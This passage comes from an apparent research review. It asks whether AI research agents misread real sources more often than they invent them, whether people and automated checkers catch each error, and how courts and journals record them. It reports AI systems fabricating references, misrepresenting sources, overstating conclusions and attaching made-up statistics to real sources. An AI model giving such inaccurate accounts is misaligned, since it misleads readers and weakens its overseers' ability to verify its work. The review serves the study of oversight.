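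The harm can spread in the meantime. In one paper in the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references were invented and tailored to the paper's narrow surgical topic. Topaz says in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that other papers already cite some of the invented works, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. A doctor who tried to trace a claim back to one of these works would find no evidence for it.

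This argument is about what happens after an overseer misses an error. It gives a reason to think that a missed misreading may do less lasting damage, but it cannot show that misreadings are easier to catch. The damage is limited only if a later reader has access to the source, opens it and finds the right passage.

Most readers may never open a cited source. Tay cites research by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who used the spread of misprints between reference lists to estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite. That may be why the misreading of the 1980 letter on addiction lasted so long. Mocan and colleagues point to a similar case, in which an unsupported claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority through repetition.

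Paywalls block some of the readers who try to check a source. For someone without a subscription, a misreading is almost as hard to correct as an invention, and finding that the source exists may make the claim seem more credible than it should.

Length has a similar effect. A reader can correct a claim about a one-page timetable in a minute, but a citation to a 400-page book with no page number gives them little idea where to look. Length also affects software, though less. Mocan and colleagues' tool found the relevant passage more often in abstracts than in full papers. The advantage of a real source is greatest when it is short and openly accessible, or when the citation gives an exact page.

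Some invented references can also be traced to a real source. The NeurIPS board suggested that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. If so, the authors know which paper they meant and can supply it. Stringhini and Blackburn found that the published versions of the NeurIPS papers already contained corrections to 26 of the 100 references that GPTZero had flagged.

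But if a model wrote the claim first and then made up a reference for it, there may be no real source to restore. Stringhini and Blackburn oppose letting authors simply replace invented references, because the AI-generated claim would stay in the paper and could still be wrong.

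## How often AI systems misread real sources and how often they invent them

An overseer's workload depends on how often each error occurs as well as on how hard it is to catch. In most studies that counted both errors in the same AI-written work, misread sources far outnumbered invented ones. The ratio was about ten to one in a set of Wikipedia articles and at least fifteen to one in a medical test and a legal test. But models still often invent sources in some tasks. Estimates of misreading range from about a tenth of citations to more than half, partly because researchers differ on how much support a source must give.

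### Both errors in the same work

Wiki Education used the AI detector Pangram to check 3,078 Wikipedia articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them. About 7% of the flagged articles (roughly 12) had fake sources, and more than two-thirds (at least 119) contained misreadings.

These percentages count articles, so they do not give the chance that any one citation is wrong. Pangram, which selected the articles, may have missed participants who rewrote a chatbot's text in their own words, and those participants may also have been the ones who checked its sources. Wiki Education described no similar review of the 2,900 unflagged articles, so its figures cannot be compared with an error rate for human writing. The programme may also have kept fake sources rare, because participants compile a bibliography before they write. A student who gave that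 list to a chatbot could easily end up with an article that cites real sources for claims they do not support.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) counted both errors citation by citation. It gave three openly available models unsolved biomedical questions and ten search tools, including one for PubMed, the main index of medical articles. The models' answers cited 4,863 identifiers of articles, clinical trials and other records, of which about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count of nonexistent identifiers was more than ten times too high because it treated a record as missing whenever a database temporarily refused the request.

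One of the three models, GLM-5.1, then acted as judge and compared each real source's title and abstract with the claim. It found that 15.9% of the sources did not support their claims. A second judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.7, found 10.6%. An abstract can omit details that are in the full article, but the rate was similar, at 16.1%, when Jeong had 149 citations judged against full texts. The weakest evidence is the human check, which was small and done by people without medical expertise. They flagged fewer errors than the AI judges and agreed with them only modestly, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.51. Still, at the lower estimate of 10.6%, misreadings would be about fifteen times as common as invented identifiers.

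Part of that gap comes from how identifiers work. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number will often belong to a real article. In one of Jeong's examples, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the PubMed number it supplied belonged to an eye study. This counts as a misreading, but the model may have guessed the number. An overseer could catch the mistake from the eye study's title alone.

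A legal test produced a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access. Across 350 questions, the answers cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, marked 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real provisions that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. Human checkers verified the citations in a sample of answers. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, and the judge never flagged an answer they considered sound.

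Four of the ten hardest questions in that test were about which article of a 2022 conciliation law covered a particular point. A model with partial recall of the law can guess an article number, and an article with that number will usually exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, compared with 23.1% for the weakest model. The models couldn't look anything up, so the results measure their recall of Colombian law, not how a research agent would perform.

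### Tasks in which models still invent sources

Models invent more when they write out a full reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most responses contained a reference that matched no indexed paper. The prompts asked for complete bibliographic details, and the models ranged from flagship systems to small open ones, so ordinary use may produce fewer inventions. In mathematics, Jeong points to ResearchMath, a 2026 dataset of research-level problems, in which Son and colleagues found that almost 54% of references did not exist. Neither result includes a misreading rate, so they cannot show which error was more common.

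AI systems invent fewer sources when they can search the web, but they still invent some. Rao and colleagues found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that ten older models and agents cited had probably never existed. Two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of all the addresses the two agents cited. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%.

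Chinese legal research is the clearest case where the two errors are closer in frequency. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had seven systems write reports on 72 topics and scored each citation from 0 to 1 on whether the source existed, whether the report described it faithfully and whether it supported the claim. The systems averaged 0.86 to 0.94 for existence, 0.92 to 0.96 for faithful description and 0.89 to 0.92 for support. These scores are not error rates, and a real court judgment that the checkers could not find would lower the existence score. Still, the scores suggest that missing sources were about as common as misdescribed ones.

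Search tools did not solve the problem there either. When Li and colleagues let one model search both laws and cases, it cited 146 cases across its reports instead of 4, but its overall citation score fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Tools that retrieve real documents before answering have had this problem for years. In 2024 Stanford tests by Magesh and colleagues, legal research products from LexisNexis and Westlaw gave false or misgrounded answers 17% to 33% of the time, as recounted by Manrique and colleagues. Those products are now old, so the range is mainly of historical interest.

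Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested deep research agents built on 14 models. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then split the report into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. Each pair went through three tests, the last two of which used an AI judge. The results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were:

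| Test | What a citation needs to pass | Share that passed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Link Works | The page opens | 94–100% |
| Relevant Content | The page covers the claim's topic | 81–96% |
| Fact Check | The page supports the claim's facts, figures and dates | 39–77% |

Between 23% and 61% of the models' citations failed Fact Check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest Fact Check score and GPT-5 Mini the lowest. Invented addresses made up at most about 6% of any model's citations. This is an upper limit because a link can also fail when a page is paywalled, deleted or closed to automated visitors.

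Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but each model may have answered only about 30. The reported shares of questions for which a model produced a cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%, which match 25 and 29 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. About 30 questions per model is enough to show a large gap between working links and supported claims, but too few to reliably rank models with similar scores.

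### Why the support scores may be too low

Fact Check gives a citation no credit if the page contradicts the claim, if the page does not mention it or if the judge is uncertain. Citing a page that does not mention the claim is a misreading under the definition used here, so it should count as a failure. But some of the claims the judge was uncertain about may have had support that the judge did not recognise.

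The way the software assigns citations probably matters more. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and the writer meant the citation at the end to support only the last one. If the source supports that sentence but doesn't cover the other two, the software records one pass and two failures, so the paragraph scores 33% even though the writer made no citation error. Background sentences like these usually share the source's topic, so they pass Relevant Content and fail Fact Check, which widens the gap between the two scores. The rule also favours models that cite a source after every sentence.

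Long pages may also be a problem. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before the relevance judge read it. A page's opening normally shows its topic, so the cut should have little effect on Relevant Content. They don't describe a cut for Fact Check, but if the same limit applied, the judge would have failed any claim whose support came after the first 5,000 characters.

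The test raises scores by passing a claim if the page is merely "consistent" with it, which is easier than showing that the page supports it. The team adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but does not report how often the judge agreed with human reviewers afterwards.

The failure rate in Jeong's results depends heavily on whether partly supported citations count as failures. The 15.9% of citations that failed had no support at all, and another 46.7% had partial support, according to the breakdown by model. Counting those as failures too would raise the rate to about 63%, slightly worse than the worst of the 11 models in the Fact Check results. (Another passage in Jeong's paper puts partial support at 28.1%, which would make the total 44%.) Two studies may therefore report that half and a sixth of an agent's citations fail when the agent's behaviour is much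 the same.

### Systems from late 2026

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems for a subtler fault, drawing conclusions that are stronger or broader than the evidence behind them. Their method picks out a report's main conclusions and has two AI agents search all the documents the report cites, one for passages that support a conclusion and the other for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge then rates the conclusion from 1, for a faithful summary, to 5. They treat a rating of 3 or more as materially misleading.

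| System | Conclusions rated 3 or more, across four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

One report concluded that a way of generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than systems built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited found that people preferred the output of Emu3, a token-based model, to that of a Stable Diffusion model. This supports the conclusion, but the report left out a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scores lower on an automated test. That result should have tempered the conclusion.

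These percentages are not rates of misreading, because the method covers only conclusions, where overstatement is most likely, and assigns one agent to find objections. It also compares each conclusion with everything the report cites, so a reader who opened only the source attached to a sentence might find that it supports the sentence and miss a conflict with another source. Ratings of 5, which include conclusions with no support at all, made up less than 2% of conclusions for each of the commercial systems.

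*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine research systems and scored them from 0 to 100 on evidence, which covers both the quality of sources and the support they give. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70 and Qwen Deep Research scored 40. These scores show that systems still differ greatly, but they are not error rates, and a score of 86 does not mean that sources supported 86% of claims. The automated evaluator and human readers agreed about evidence in only 59% of comparisons, less often than for any other quality.

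### Deeper searches

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research leads to better citations. They limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are the individual searches and page visits an agent makes. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at least 92% of the time, but Fact Check scores fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
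| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6). Onweller and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. An agent that has opened a hundred pages has many more chances to mix up which fact came from which page than one that has opened two.

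The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error for this test, and a score like 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations. Most of GPT-5.4's decline happened at the two ends of the range, with a loss of only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. In the main benchmark, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4 passed 47.7% of the time, which is higher than its score in this test at any limit above 2 calls. Longer reports may also contain more background sentences for the software to pair with the wrong citation.

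Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, but among reports from the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference. Their test measured overstatement, so it does not refute the Fact Check results. It suggests that some of the harm people attribute to long searches may come from the design of the systems that run them.

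### Where the errors begin

Deep research systems usually divide the work among several AI agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three openly available systems of this kind. When the citations on a sentence in the final report did not support it, they first compared the sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it, usually the orchestrator. If that material did not support the sentence, or if a citation had gone missing at that step, they attributed the error to that agent. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the agent that had written the material.

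Citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less often than the researcher agents that supplied it with material (31% of sampled sentences, compared with 71%). Many of the researcher agents' mistakes never reached the report.

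Only about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements that went beyond what the agent had received. The rest were citation errors, in which a well-founded statement lost some or all of its citations or relied on a note that had none. Missing citations are not misreadings, so AI-Q's overall failure rate of 41% overstates how often it misread sources. Applying the 31% share to that rate suggests that about 13% of its claims had no basis in the material the agent was using. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors involved unfounded content, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

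Combining documents seems to be the risky step. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes 3.8% of the time when they extracted passages from a single page, and 62% of the time when they summarised all the pages from a search together. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researchers' notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The tracing method is also imperfect, as its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

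Some errors may arise because an agent cites pages it has not opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on the short extracts in search results, which may leave out a condition or exception stated elsewhere on the page.

### How often people misread sources

People also misread sources, and medical researchers have measured how often since the 1980s. They call the problem "quotation error", where a quotation is any claim that an article attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong. About half of the errors (8.0% of all quotations) were major, which usually means that the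 source did not support the claim at all. Minor errors include citing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate the wide use of chatbots. The error rate did not improve over that period. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier analysis by the same pair (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a higher figure of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from a change in method. Articles often cite the same source more than once, and some studies reported only the number of sources. In the newer analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in those studies, which lowered their error rates. When they applied the new method to the studies in the 2015 analysis, the old figure fell to 17.0%.

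Individual studies of human writing varied so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. An AI system with an error rate of 20% or 30% is therefore within the human range. Jeong's unsupported citations, at 10.6% or 15.9%, are best compared with the 8.0% of human quotations that had major errors. The AI agents did worse on those figures, but the comparison is loose because AI judges checked the agents' citations and human raters checked the journals'. The agents were also answering unsolved questions, while the journal authors were mostly writing about their own research.

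People also misread sources much more often than they invent them. Even in 2025, when many authors used AI, Zhao and colleagues estimated that less than 2% of the references in each collection they studied were invented. If agents misread sources only as often as people do, an overseer would still have many errors to find, because agents cite so much. Google's deep research agent cited 113 pages for an average question in Rao and colleagues' data. If it misread 16.9% of them, an average report would contain about 19 misreadings.

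## Whether people notice misread sources

To catch a misreading, a person has to open the source and recognise that it does not support the claim. People who use AI search rarely open the sources, and researchers say they check whether a source exists more often than they check what it contains. Much less is known about how well people spot misreadings once they open the source. No one appears to have published an experiment that planted both misread and invented sources and compared how often the same readers caught each.

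### How often people open cited sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links to sources that Google places above the search results. People clicked one of those links in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked ordinary search results in 8% of visits when there was an Overview, compared with 15% when there wasn't.

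The 1% figure misses some clicks. The researchers counted a click only if it was the person's next action and led to one of the first three sources. They also collected the Overviews in April, and some may have cited different pages in March. But even if the true figure were five times as high, people would have opened no cited source in 95% of visits.

Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students more reason to check by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but let them decide whether to look at the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but moved the mouse over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. Twelve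 students are too few for precise estimates, and nothing important depended on the answers to questions such as why leaves change colour.

### Trust in citations that nobody has checked

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when someone hovered over it.

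Even random citations raised trust in an answer, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a "check" meant only looking at the address. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the trust added by having a citation, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

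The random links were a crude kind of misreading, because they led to real pages about something else. A link to a football club's website under an answer about tax looks wrong immediately. Research agents' misreadings are usually harder to spot, because most of the pages the agents cite are on the right topic.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a similar experiment with links that were broken, invented or otherwise invalid. They showed AI-generated search answers to 4,927 US adults and randomly varied whether the answers had links and whether the links were valid. Invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones did. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, so at least some of them used the links. But the researchers measured trust in the whole answer and did not ask whether anyone had noticed a bad link.

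The two experiments differ too much in design to refute the view that misreadings are harder to notice, though their results seem to contradict it. People trusted answers less when the links led to irrelevant real pages, but not when the links were invalid. However, Ding and colleagues' participants could see that an address was irrelevant without opening it, while an invented address can look normal until somebody clicks it. Neither experiment included a relevant page that failed to support the answer.

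### What researchers say they check

People who write or review research have more reason to check sources than people using a search engine. Rao and colleagues describe a "verification gap" among them, in which 87% claim that they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 77% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references. Both figures come from the *GhostCite* survey, which had 94 valid responses, but they cover different groups and different kinds of checks.

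The 87% are 65 of the 75 respondents who used AI tools. They said they would always look up a reference from an AI tool in an index such as Google Scholar, even if it looked perfect, which checks whether the reference exists. The 77% are 23 of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, of whom 18 skimmed the reference section and 5 did not check it. A researcher could truthfully give both answers if they look up their own references and skim other people's.

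Another question in the survey was about support:

| What respondents said they did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always look up a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool | 65 of 75 | 87% |
| Check every time that a cited paper contains the claim | 48 of 84 | 57% |
| Check the reference section carefully when reviewing | 7 of 30 | 23% |

The 30-point difference between the first two rows suggests that authors check whether a source exists more often than whether it supports their claim. The comparison is imperfect because the first question was about AI-generated references and the second was about references in general. An author might also cite a familiar paper from memory and still describe it correctly. The researchers warn that respondents may have exaggerated their diligence, since 41.5% admitted copying reference details from the internet without checking them.

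Asked what they looked for in a reference list, 28 reviewers chose missing related work and 10 chose whether the papers existed. None of the reported answers was about whether the papers supported the claims, though the survey may not have offered that option. Only two reviewers frequently clicked a DOI link to confirm that a paper existed. The reviewers interviewed by Fang and colleagues said they lacked guidance on checking citations. Some thought AI summaries of cited papers could help but were reluctant to rely fully on an AI system's judgement.

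### Whether people see the error once they look

Wiki Education had spot-checked new Wikipedia editors' work for years, mainly to confirm that the citations were real. Its staff realised how common misreadings were only when they read the sources, because most of the edits they reverted had looked acceptable at first. University instructors who tried to verify their students' work often reached the same conclusion about AI-written text.

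People who read the sources could see these misreadings, but the articles were an easy test because so many of their citations failed. A single misreading among a hundred sound citations would be much easier to miss. Wiki Education also could not count the misreadings its staff overlooked.

Published errors also can't show how often people miss errors. The misquotations that Jergas and Baethge counted in medical journals had survived whatever checks authors, reviewers and editors made, but nobody knows how many others those checks caught. Researchers need to plant errors to measure the rate at which people miss them.

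Medical journals have tested peer reviewers by adding errors to papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, describes a test in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, examined each paper. On average, they found about three of the nine major errors. In an earlier test, described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

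Both experiments show that experts can miss most of the serious errors in a paper they have agreed to criticise, though neither was designed to measure how well reviewers catch citation errors. Misreadings might be even harder to catch, because a reviewer has to open the cited source to find one.

How much this matters depends on how often people open sources at all. Suppose that anyone who opens an invented source recognises the problem, but that people recognise only 60% of the misreadings they open, in line with the accuracy of the specialists tested by Huang and colleagues. This is roughly what they would catch among 1,000 errors of each kind:

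| Share of sources people open | Invented sources caught | Misreadings caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 600 |

Suppose there are 1,000 invented sources and 1,000 misread ones. If people open 1% of them, they miss 990 invented sources and 994 misreadings, so the difference hardly matters. An overseer who opens every source would catch all the invented ones but still miss 400 misreadings. It is therefore mainly careful overseers who are affected by how hard misreadings are to recognise.

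### Errors caught in court filings

Court filings might be a good place to compare the two errors, because lawyers have a strong incentive to check their opponents' citations. Charlotin had recorded 1,522 court decisions about AI-generated errors by 30 May 2026. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analysed an earlier version of this record, with 719 cases, and found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error.

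The 50 most recent decisions in the May version, dated 19 to 29 May, follow the same pattern:

| Type of error | Decisions that record it |
|---|---|
| Fabricated source | 42 |
| Misrepresented source | 28 |
| False quote | 14 |

The numbers add up to more than 50 because many filings contained several types of error. Two decisions had no category. Twelve recorded only fabricated sources, and one recorded only misrepresented sources. Of the 28 decisions that recorded a misrepresented source, 26 also recorded a fabricated one.

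These figures do not show that AI systems invent legal sources more often than they misread them, because the database contains only errors that somebody caught. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases from the database in which opposing lawyers or the court had identified the errors. An opposing lawyer who cannot find a cited case has an obvious reason to complain, but one who finds it must still read it and convince a judge that the filing misdescribes it.

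Charlotin's database also generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so errors that don't look like the work of AI are likely to be left out. Lawyers misdescribed precedents long before chatbots existed, so a misdescribed case gives a judge little reason to suspect AI, while a nonexistent case gives much more. The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 39 of the 50 decisions, which suggests that the errors themselves were often the main evidence of AI use.

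Depending on how strong this selection is, the database counts are consistent with either problem being more common. Suppose that 90% of filings with fabricated sources reach the database, but only 30% of those with misrepresented sources do. The 42 recorded filings with fabrications would then represent about 47 actual filings, and the 28 with misrepresentations would represent about 93, making misrepresentation twice as common. If both kinds were equally likely to be recorded, fabrication would be one and a half times as common.

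The overlap between the errors is more informative, but it has two plausible explanations. An invented case may prompt a judge to examine the other citations and find misreadings that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Or lawyers who file AI-written text without checking it may submit both kinds of error together. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that nobody had challenged.

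### The missing experiment

Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to AI errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups such studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. In one of them, Kaate and colleagues had an AI-generated customer profile invent an answer to a question it had no data on, and recorded whether users adopted the answer. This tests whether people accept invented content, but not whether they notice a bad citation.

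*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a more relevant design. Participants judge AI-generated answers about science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers are wrong. Some participants get the original article, others get the three most relevant passages, and the rest get an AI-written explanation. The researchers record accuracy, response time and confidence. This tests whether people notice when an AI system has misreported a document in front of them, but not whether they notice that a document does not exist.

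A direct comparison would give the same readers equal time to check reports that contain both kinds of error. Each claim would have three versions: one with a supporting source, one with an invented source, and one with a real source on the right topic that does not support the claim. Each reader would see one version of each claim, chosen at random, so that differences between claims would not distort the comparison. The misreadings would need to range from wrong dates to overstated conclusions, because wrong dates alone could make misreadings look too easy to catch.

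Researchers should ask some readers only whether they would approve the report, and tell others to look for bad citations. The first group would show how often people check citations without being prompted, and the second how well they check when they try. Software could record which sources each reader opened, to separate errors readers missed because they never opened the source from errors they missed after opening it. The researchers would also need to count the sound citations that readers flagged, since a reader who flagged everything would catch every error.

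Such an experiment need not be large. If readers caught 80% of invented sources and 60% of misreadings, about 80 independent judgements of each kind of error would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A real study would need more judgements, because those made by the same reader are not independent.

The time limit could strongly affect the result. With 20 minutes for 50 citations, readers might look up every source but read only a few. With a whole day, they could read the relevant part of each one, and the gap might narrow. Testing several time limits would show how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of time.

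## Whether automated checkers notice misread sources

The best AI checkers catch most of the errors of both kinds that researchers plant, but they miss misreadings more often than invented sources. In one direct comparison, an agent running on GPT-5 missed about 2% of legal citations that led to no case or to the wrong one, and 16% of those that misdescribed a real case. False alarms were a bigger problem, since more than half of the agent's flags were wrong.

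A checker's *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that mark real errors. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound citations that it flags. A checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall, but its flags would not help an overseer find the errors.

### How a program checks that a source exists

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe an existence checker called CiteTracer, which works in four steps:

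1. **Extract the reference.** Software finds each entry in a paper's bibliography. A language model compares the extracted text with an image of the page and sorts it into fields such as title, authors, year and DOI.
2. **Look for the work.** The program searches its own record of confirmed references, then any links in the entry, then eight scholarly databases, and finally the web. It stops as soon as it can confirm the reference.
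3. **Compare the fields.** Simple rules ignore differences in capital letters, punctuation and common abbreviations. A language model examines any differences that remain.
4. **Give a verdict.** The reference is real, hallucinated or uncertain.

The "uncertain" verdict covers cases such as a nickname in an author list or page numbers that no public database records. It prevents some false accusations but is hard to get right. CiteTracer uses a separate judging model for each verdict. When Li, Lin and Ma replaced these models with one general judge, CiteTracer's score on uncertain cases fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

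The full system gave the right diagnosis for 97.1% of 2,450 test references, some sound and some with a deliberate error in one field. It caught 99.8% of the references with a provable error. It also labelled 3.3% of the sound ones as hallucinated when it read them from clean bibliography files, and 6.8% when it extracted them from PDFs. The label "hallucinated" is broad here and includes real papers with a wrong year.

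CiteTracer did equally well on 957 invented references from papers that conference organisers had rejected, labelling 97.1% of them as hallucinated and the rest as uncertain. However, the organisers had already caught all of these references, so the test left out any that were too well disguised for them to find. It also included no genuine references, so it could not measure false alarms.

### Existence checks on ordinary references

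Checkers often do worse on references from real papers. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, compared eight systems on two sets of references. In the first set, the sound references came from clean database records and the researchers made the fakes by altering others. In the second, both kinds came from real manuscripts and other scholarly records. The results for three of the systems were:

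| System | False-alarm rate, altered set | False-alarm rate, real-world set | Precision, altered set | Precision, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4% | 5% | 95% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 79% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 100% | 21% |

Precision fell for all three, but for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro caught 75% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the sound references in both tests. Its precision fell only because fakes made up 41% of the first set and 14% of the second, so a larger share of the references it flagged were sound. The same change explains about 14 of the 20 points that CiteAudit lost. GPT-5.2 did perform worse, as it flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the first set and 1,379 of 2,889 in the second. When Shi and colleagues looked into the poor results of commercial models, they found that chatbots did not reliably search for a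 reference even when told to.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) independently tested five free tools. They checked 104 references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, wrong authors and faulty DOIs. The tools included RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues used in their conference audit, and Hallucinator, which Stringhini and Blackburn used in theirs.

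| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and one contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking could easily change with another sample. Still, even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms to errors in extracting references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records.

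Extraction errors also contributed to the withdrawn estimate that 17% of citations in AI survey papers pointed to works that could not be found. That estimate counted 939 "phantom" citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* traces each one to the papers' source files and finds that none was a fabricated reference. Most were real works, and 208 matched nothing in the bibliographies. The re-audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or about 0.14%.

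The first automated pass marked 49 references as missing or mismatched, but only five of these were among the 13 fabrications. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. One of the eight credited a paper on a method called REPE to three authors. A paper on REPE exists, but it has six authors, a different title and a different conference. The auditor had to review 326 entries by hand, with help from an AI assistant, to find all 13.

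### How a program checks what a source supports

A support checker has to do more. The stock-analysis report described earlier stated that the UK regulator had accepted Amazon's commitments and closed its investigation in February 2024. A typical program would check this sentence as follows:

1. **Split the sentence into claims.** One claim is that the regulator accepted the commitments, and another is that it closed the case in February 2024.
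2. **Fetch the source.** The program downloads the regulator's page.
3. **Find the relevant passages.** For the date, this is the line in the timetable that records the closure on 3 November.
4. **Judge entailment.** A language model decides whether the passage makes the claim true. Here it should accept the first claim and reject the second.

Each step can fail. The program might download a login page instead of the source, or retrieve the introduction and miss the timetable. If each step worked 95% of the time and the failures were independent, all four would work only about 81% of the time.

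Even splitting a citing sentence into claims takes judgement. According to *Understanding before verifying* (2026), the sentence may combine several claims, contain information that nobody would expect the source to support, or describe a finding from a different angle. The paper's proposed method therefore rewrites the claim before looking for evidence.

Many tests of support checkers skip the early steps of checking a source. Mocan and colleagues point out that some benchmarks use only abstracts and others supply the claim in advance. A high score on such a test shows that a model can judge a claim against text it has been given, but not that it can find the right text in a long document.

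Liu and colleagues' collection of wrong citations tests only the last step. For each of 504 correct and 949 incorrect citations, they gave eight recent models the citing sentence and the relevant passage from the source. With their reasoning modes on, the models correctly judged whether the citation was right in 95% to 98% of cases. They were much worse at naming the kind of error, scoring between 47 and 60 out of 100 on a measure that weights every category equally. The first result matters more for oversight, because an overseer mainly needs to know that something is wrong.

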